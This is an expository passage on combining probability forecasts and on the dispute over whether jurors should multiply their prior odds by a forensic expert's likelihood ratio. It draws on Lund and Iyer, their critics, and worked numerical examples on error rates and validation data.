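*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) considers when a receiver should "anti-extremize", or move an average towards the middle. It models experts who share a starting point and then each see a private sample. Suppose two people start with a flat curve for the drawing pin and together see it land point up three times in a row, so both are at 0.8 for the next throw. Each then privately sees it land point up twice in five throws and moves to 0.6. Someone who had seen all thirteen throws would be at 0.53, so pushing the average of 0.6 away from 0.5 would take the receiver in the wrong direction.

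No single factor can therefore suit every group of forecasters. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of language-model forecasts, instead estimates the coefficients from past forecasts, both for averages of probabilities and for sums of log-odds, and compares the results with fixed rules. The estimated coefficients account for overlap and overconfidence without separate measurements of either, provided the forecasters and the questions stay much the same.

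Choosing a factor in this way requires a score that depends on the probabilities themselves. Tammet and colleagues point out that different rules often give probabilities on the same side of 0.5. For forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying gives 0.63, so a test that only counted correct yes-or-no predictions would score them equally. The difference can still matter to a decision. If a woman organising a fête would lose £100 to rain outdoors and could hire a hall for £80, she should stay outdoors if the probability of rain is 0.75 and hire the hall if it is 0.90.

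## Forensic experts and jurors

Someone who multiplies her own odds by a forecaster's odds is treating his odds as a likelihood ratio. Forensic scientists often state a likelihood ratio directly. For example, an expert who has compared a footprint from a burglary with a suspect's shoe might tell the court that his findings are 1,000 times as probable if that shoe made the print as if another shoe did. Many writers on forensic evidence would advise jurors to multiply their prior odds by 1,000.

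Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, traces the framework behind this practice to work Lindley published in 1977. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the UK's Royal Statistical Society both recommend likelihood ratios, and American forensic scientists use them mainly for DNA. Likelihood ratios are attractive because they divide the work between the expert and the jurors. The expert knows about shoes but hasn't heard the suspect's alibi, so he can't say how probable it is that the suspect was at the house. He reports the strength of his own findings, and the jurors combine it with everything else they have heard.

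The jurors' prior odds can matter more than the expert's likelihood ratio. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives a hypothetical example with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one gun on a list of 100,000, each equally likely beforehand to be the one fired. The final odds for that gun are only 1 to 10, a credence of about 0.09.

### Whose likelihood ratio

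A juror who follows Bayes' rule uses

juror's new odds = juror's prior odds × juror's likelihood ratio

The expert can do the same for himself:

expert's new odds = expert's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

The advice to multiply by the expert's 1,000 mixes the two:

juror's new odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) that this hybrid rule has no basis in Bayesian decision theory, which tells a person how to revise her own opinions and doesn't tell her to borrow part of the calculation from someone else. In their 2022 paper, which quotes de Finetti's "subjective squared", they say the juror should instead treat the expert's statement as her evidence. Since she has heard him say "1,000" but hasn't examined the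 shoe herself, she needs to judge how probable it was that he would say this if the suspect's shoe made the print, and how probable if another shoe did.

### How the chance of error caps the ratio

Suppose the other evidence leaves a juror with prior odds of 1 to 100 that the suspect's shoe made the print. The expert reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000 because the print and the shoe share a pattern of wear that he would expect on one other shoe in 1,000. Under the hybrid rule, the juror's odds become 10 to 1, a credence of 0.91.

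But she thinks laboratories make mistakes. If the suspect's shoe made the print, she gives a probability of 0.95 that the expert would notice the match and say 1,000. If another shoe made it, she thinks he would say 1,000 about three times in 1,000: once because the other shoe happened to have the same wear, and twice because someone mixed up the samples or misread the print. Her likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.003, or about 317. Her odds become 3.17, which is a credence of 0.76.

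The table shows what happens if the pattern of wear is more or less rare, while her opinion of the laboratory stays the same.

| Ratio the expert states | Her own ratio | Her new credence | Credence under the hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 317 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 1 million | 475 | 0.83 | 0.9999 |
| 1 billion | 475 | 0.83 | 0.9999999 |

Her ratio can't rise above 0.95/0.002, or 475, however rare the pattern is. Once a coincidence is much less probable than a mistake, making it rarer hardly changes how often the expert would wrongly report a match. Missed matches matter far less, since her ratio for his 1,000 would rise only from 317 to 333 if he never missed one. To reach a credence of 0.99 from the same prior, she would have to believe that he wrongly reports a match less than about once in 10,000 comparisons.

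The table assumes that mistakes are equally common whatever ratio he states. If a laboratory rechecked its most striking results, the cap for those results would be higher.

### When the juror can use the expert's ratio

The hybrid rule can still give the right answer. Suppose the juror believes that the expert gives every possible finding the probabilities she would give it herself if she had his data and training, and that he never makes a slip. Several different findings might lead him to state the ratio r. Each is r times as probable if the suspect's shoe made the print (H) as if it didn't, so the same is true of them all together:

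P(he says r | H) = Σ P(finding | H) = r × Σ P(finding | not H) = r × P(he says r | not H)

where the sums cover the findings that would lead him to say r. Her likelihood ratio for his statement is then r itself. DeGroot's reason for adopting a trusted forecaster's probability works in the same way. In 2017, Lund and Iyer accepted that a juror might reasonably use the expert's ratio if she had grounds to think it was close enough to her own. By 2022 they thought that exact agreement would be "exceedingly coincidental at best".

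Trusting an expert this far means believing that, when the samples come from different sources, he will state a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons, and a ratio of a billion or more at most once in a billion. A juror who thinks that mix-ups produce a false match even once in 10,000 comparisons can't consistently take a stated ratio of a billion at face value.

His ratio may also differ from hers because they have different alternatives in mind. If the suspect isn't the source, someone else is, and the bottom half of the ratio is an average over the other people it might be:

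likelihood ratio = P(findings | suspect) / Σ wⱼ P(findings | person j)

where wⱼ is the probability that person j is the source if the suspect isn't. Suppose a partial DNA profile from a crime scene matches the suspect. One unrelated person in 1,000 has the same profile, but a brother would have it with probability 0.1. An expert who has never heard of a brother says 1,000. A juror who thinks that, if it wasn't the suspect, there is a 5 per cent chance that it was his brother has a denominator of 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.00595. Her ratio is 168, even if she trusts the laboratory completely. So the division of labour isn't as clean as it looks, because the expert's ratio can depend on prior probabilities that are supposed to be the jurors' business.

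People who agree about the alternatives can still choose different statistical models, and so reach different but coherent probabilities from the same data. Lund and Iyer describe a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Someone who is sure the tosses are fair gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. Someone who is unsure of the coin's bias, and started by treating every bias as equally probable, gives 0.6. Someone who suspects that each toss influences the next gives about 0.3.

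Lund and Iyer's 2017 paper applies this point to glass, using a textbook case with ten measurements from a broken window and five from fragments found on a suspect. To calculate a ratio, the expert needs to know how much glass varies within one window and between windows. A survey of 2,269 pieces of glass rules out some models of this variation, but many still fit. Lund and Iyer therefore want an expert who states a ratio to show how much it varies across all the models that pass a stated test of plausibility, then repeat this with stricter and looser tests.

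### Replies from forensic scientists

The 2017 paper drew several replies within a year. Two of them accused Lund and Iyer of misrepresenting the view they criticized, but the alleged misrepresentation was different in each.

In *A response to “NIST experts urge caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method”*, Morrison (2017) describes an expert who makes up a ratio from training and experience as a straw man. Morrison agrees that jurors shouldn't rely on such a number, but thinks a ratio can instead come from relevant data, measurements and a statistical model tested on pairs of known origin. If the tests resemble the case and the results are good, the jury is justified in using the ratio. If the results are only fair, the jury can choose a more cautious figure.

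Morrison also denies that different models are a problem for the court. A judge deciding whether to admit evidence from a system needs to know whether that system works well enough in conditions like those of the case, not what result another system would have given. The ratio does depend on who else could have committed the crime. If a criminal and a suspect both have blond hair, it will be much larger when the other possible culprits live in Beijing than when they live in Stockholm. Morrison says the expert should tell the jury which population he used, so that they can decide whether it was the right one.

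Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, say that nobody has ever recommended the hybrid rule. They too call it indefensible, and write that a juror "must assign their own LR". At trial, they say, the expert explains his likelihood ratio, his methods and how well those methods have performed, and lawyers cross-examine him. The jury then accepts, rejects or modifies the ratio. Gittelson and colleagues add that jurors very rarely think in terms of prior and posterior odds, so the worry is more academic than practical.

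Gittelson and colleagues were also worried about the effect of the criticism. Lund and Iyer's argument came up in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared. They feared that if courts accepted ratios only where experts could calculate them precisely, experts in other fields would go back to flatly stating that two samples match, which is worse.

Their claim that nobody recommends the hybrid rule is hard to accept. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, quote a 2016 textbook by Robertson, Vignaux and Berger, which suggests that a witness tell the jury that "my evidence makes them R times higher", where "them" means the odds. The textbook recommends this wording because it tells the jury what to do with the number. Robertson and Berger also co-wrote the 2018 reply. Cuellar (2025) discusses Lund and Iyer's objection and calls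 it interesting, but still recommends that jurors use the expert's ratio directly. A witness who talks this way may well expect jurors to discount what he says if they distrust him, but the formula he gives them doesn't account for their distrust.

Other forensic statisticians defended the hybrid rule. Aitken and Nordgaard, whose 2018 article Lund and Iyer examine line by line, call it "an excellent method" for passing information from an expert to a decision maker. They argue that the juror and the expert each have background information the other lacks. If the juror's extra information has no bearing on the expert's findings, and the expert's has no bearing on the juror's prior odds, then multiplying her prior odds by his likelihood ratio gives the odds that one person with all the information would reach.

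Lund and Iyer reply that Aitken and Nordgaard's argument needs these facts to be irrelevant to each other given everything else the two people know, and that ordinary independence, which the reports of DeGroot's two experts also had, doesn't guarantee this. They also object that the expert's contribution to the calculation includes modelling choices, which a juror has no duty to treat as facts. The second objection seems more serious for a juror. The first shows that the argument needs a stronger assumption, which could still be reasonable in many cases.

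In a second reply, Aitken, Nordgaard, Taroni and Biedermann rely on a theorem of Good's. Let x be the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty and y its probability if he is innocent, and assume that the value of the evidence depends only on these two numbers. Now add an irrelevant fact with probability θ, such as a coin landing heads in another town. The two probabilities become θx and θy, but the value of the evidence shouldn't change. So for some function f,

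f(θx, θy) = f(x, y)

whatever θ is, and this is possible only if the value depends on x/y alone. They conclude that the likelihood ratio is the only logical way to evaluate evidence.

Lund and Iyer accept the theorem, but it concerns one person's x and y. Good explicitly imagined a judge sitting alone, to avoid the complications of several people with different probabilities. The theorem specifies what form a juror's own evaluation should take, but it doesn't imply that she should use the expert's x and y, or that the expert must announce his ratio.

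### What remains in dispute

Both sides think probabilities are personal. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, a guide for scientists who do report likelihood ratios, says that these ratios are personal too, and that experts "assign" probabilities instead of estimating a correct value. Both sides also think that experts should leave the question of guilt to the court, that jurors may reject what an expert tells them, and that test results matter.

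Gittelson and colleagues want the expert to present a likelihood ratio in every scientific assessment of the strength of evidence and explain where it came from, although they are open to suggestions about how best to communicate it. Lund and Iyer instead think he should use whichever scale has performed best in tests, which might be a likelihood ratio, a category such as "identification" or a score in arbitrary units. A juror who conditions on his statement can work with any of these, just as she could with a red or green card.

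Morrison thinks a juror may adopt an expert's likelihood ratio as it stands if the system that produced it has performed well enough in tests. Lund and Iyer say that no amount of testing makes the expert's opinion hers. For modest ratios, this disagreement makes little practical difference. If tests show that a system gives ratios near 1,000 about a thousand times as often for samples from the same source as for samples from different sources, a juror who works out her own ratio will also arrive at about 1,000. The disagreement matters more when an expert reports a ratio of a billion, because nobody can run enough tests to check a figure that large directly.

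### How validation data change a juror's ratio

In a validation test, experts examine samples whose true source the organisers know. A juror can estimate her likelihoods by counting the results, as a receiver can by counting a forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes. Lund and Iyer (2024) show how much difference using these results could make.

In their main example, a fingerprint examiner compares a print from a doorknob with a suspect's finger and says "identification". The juror begins with only a few opinions about him, such as that he says "identification" more often when the prints come from the same finger than when they don't. She treats all the habits that fit these opinions as equally probable. On average, she gives "identification" a probability of 8/15 if the finger is the same and 2/15 if it isn't, so her ratio is 4. The examiner then shows her these results, which Lund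 and Iyer take from a published study of fingerprint examiners:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 3,663 (61.4%) | 1,856 (31.1%) | 450 (7.5%) |
| Different fingers | 6 (0.15%) | 455 (11.1%) | 3,622 (88.7%) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 418 | 2.8 | 0.08 |

Her ratio for "identification" rises to 358. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the examiner's word alone would have raised her credence to 0.04, and the test results bring it to 0.78. Her ratio stays below 418 because she in effect adds one to each count, which turns six false identifications into seven.

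Those six mistakes among more than 4,000 comparisons largely determine the strength of the evidence, so estimating it precisely takes a great many tests. Lund and Iyer find that her ratios for the other two conclusions barely change once a study has about 500 comparisons, but her ratio for "identification" is still rising after 5,000. They conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether a method "has been validated", as if testing could ever be complete.

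A perfect test record also limits how much weight a juror can give a reported match. Lund and Iyer suggest that a juror who knows nothing about the chemistry of glass could still understand that experts made no mistakes in 100 blind tests with glass from different manufacturers. If she started out thinking every error rate was equally probable, she should now expect a mistake about once in 102 comparisons. Her likelihood ratio for a reported match therefore can't be much above 100, whatever number the expert attaches to it.

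Test results can also show that a neutral-sounding statement, such as "inconclusive", is evidence for one side. In a study of cartridge cases that Lund and Iyer cite, examiners said "inconclusive" in 1 per cent of comparisons when the same gun had fired both cases and in 33.7 per cent when different guns had. That is a ratio of about 1/33, which is strong evidence that the guns were different. In the fingerprint table, the same word has a ratio of 2.8 in favour of the same finger. The difference may partly reflect laboratory rules, since some laboratories restrict when an examiner may rule a gun out.

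In another version of the example, the examiner states a ratio of a billion. The juror expects the base-10 logarithm of his ratios to average about 5 for the same finger and −5 for different fingers, but she gives this opinion only as much weight as a single observation of each kind. She then treats his billion as a ratio of only about 2. With these assumptions, a larger number would not raise her ratio much, because she has so little idea of what he tends to say in either case.

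Lund and Iyer then imagine test results in which the logarithms of his stated ratios average 8 for the same finger and −12.5 for different fingers, with a variance of 25 in both cases. As the tests accumulate, her opinion approaches Lindley's model of the expert as a measuring instrument. Even with unlimited tests, she would treat his ratio of a billion as only about 10,000, because his stated ratios are more extreme than his record supports. She can correct for his exaggeration without knowing how he calculates his figures.

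The hybrid rule also doesn't work when two experts give different ratios for the same evidence. If one says 100 and the other 30, a juror can't use both, and multiplying them would count the evidence twice. In one of Lund and Iyer's examples, a juror with vague opinions about both experts gets a ratio of 4.35 for the pair of statements. The ratio grows if she learns how each expert has done in tests.

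A range causes a similar problem. Suppose an expert says that his likelihood ratio lies between 100 and 10,000, and a juror has prior odds of 1 to 1,000. The hybrid rule gives her a credence anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91. A juror who treats the range as data gets a single credence, because she asks how probable it was that he would report that range under each hypothesis. Its width affects her credence only if she thinks he tends to give wider ranges under one hypothesis than under the other.

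Validation data don't remove the need for judgment. The fingerprint table mixes clear prints with smudged ones, and 358 could be far too high for a badly smudged print. A table for smudged prints alone would be more relevant but would contain fewer comparisons. A calculated ratio of the kind Morrison recommends has an advantage here because it can reflect the amount of detail in a particular print, whereas "identification" covers good and bad prints alike. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) cites numerical systems for fingermarks, handwriting, petrol in fire debris and MDMA tablets. Jurors would still need to see how such systems had performed.

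Lund and Iyer propose that experts publish a spreadsheet with a row for every test, giving the conditions and the result. Lawyers on each side could then point the jury to the tests they consider most like the case. Lund and Iyer accept that few jurors would do the calculations, and that anyone who summarises the data for them must choose what to include.

### How jurors understand the number

All of this assumes that the jurors understand what a likelihood ratio is. Lund and Iyer cite two studies (Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson 2013; Thompson and Newman 2015) as finding that many lay people mistake it for the final odds. A juror who made this mistake in the footprint case would take the reported ratio of 1,000 to mean odds of 1,000 to 1, and arrive at a credence of 0.999. She would have reached 0.91 by the hybrid rule and 0.76 by relying on her own opinion of the laboratory, so the misunderstanding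 would distort her credence more than the hybrid rule would.

Cuellar calls this mistake a modern form of the prosecutor's fallacy. In the older form, a prosecutor argues that the defendant is probably guilty because the evidence would be improbable if the defendant were innocent. Someone who treats the likelihood ratio as the final odds makes the same error, because the two are equal only if the prior odds are 1.

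Cuellar illustrates the fallacy with a case adapted from a real one. A murdered man's jacket was missing the pull tab from a zip, and a year later police found a similar tab in the defendant's garden. A manufacturer had made 5 million such tabs for the state. Cuellar guesses that there were 100 times as many tabs of other kinds, so a tab picked at random would match about one time in 101, and the likelihood ratio is 101. A prosecutor who mistook that ratio for the odds that the tab came from the jacket would claim to be 99 per cent sure that it did. But if every tab in the state was equally likely to be the one in the garden, the prior odds that it came from the jacket were 1 to 505 million, and the final odds are about 1 to 5 million.

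The guess about other tabs has no effect on that answer. If there were only 50 times as many, the ratio would fall to 51, but the prior odds would rise to 1 to 255 million, so the final odds would still be 1 to 5 million. The guess does matter to a juror whose prior comes from other evidence. If she starts at odds of 1 to 100 and uses the expert's ratio, she ends at a probability of 0.50 with the first guess and 0.34 with the second. Cuellar notes that a statistician has no special knowledge of how many zip tabs there are, and a juror is unlikely to know either.

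Some experts use words instead of numbers. On the European scale that Cuellar describes, a ratio of 50 counts as "moderate" support, 500 as "moderately strong" and 5,000 as "strong". Words may be easier to follow, but a juror can't multiply her odds by "moderately strong", as Lund and Iyer point out. She could still update on the phrase if she knew how often experts used it for samples from the same source and for samples from different sources. Cuellar reports that there is still no consensus on how best to express forensic conclusions, partly because it isn't clear how listeners understand them. Morrison thinks the remedy for confusion is to research how to explain ratios better, since an expert under oath can't replace a correct statement with a simpler one that he knows is wrong.
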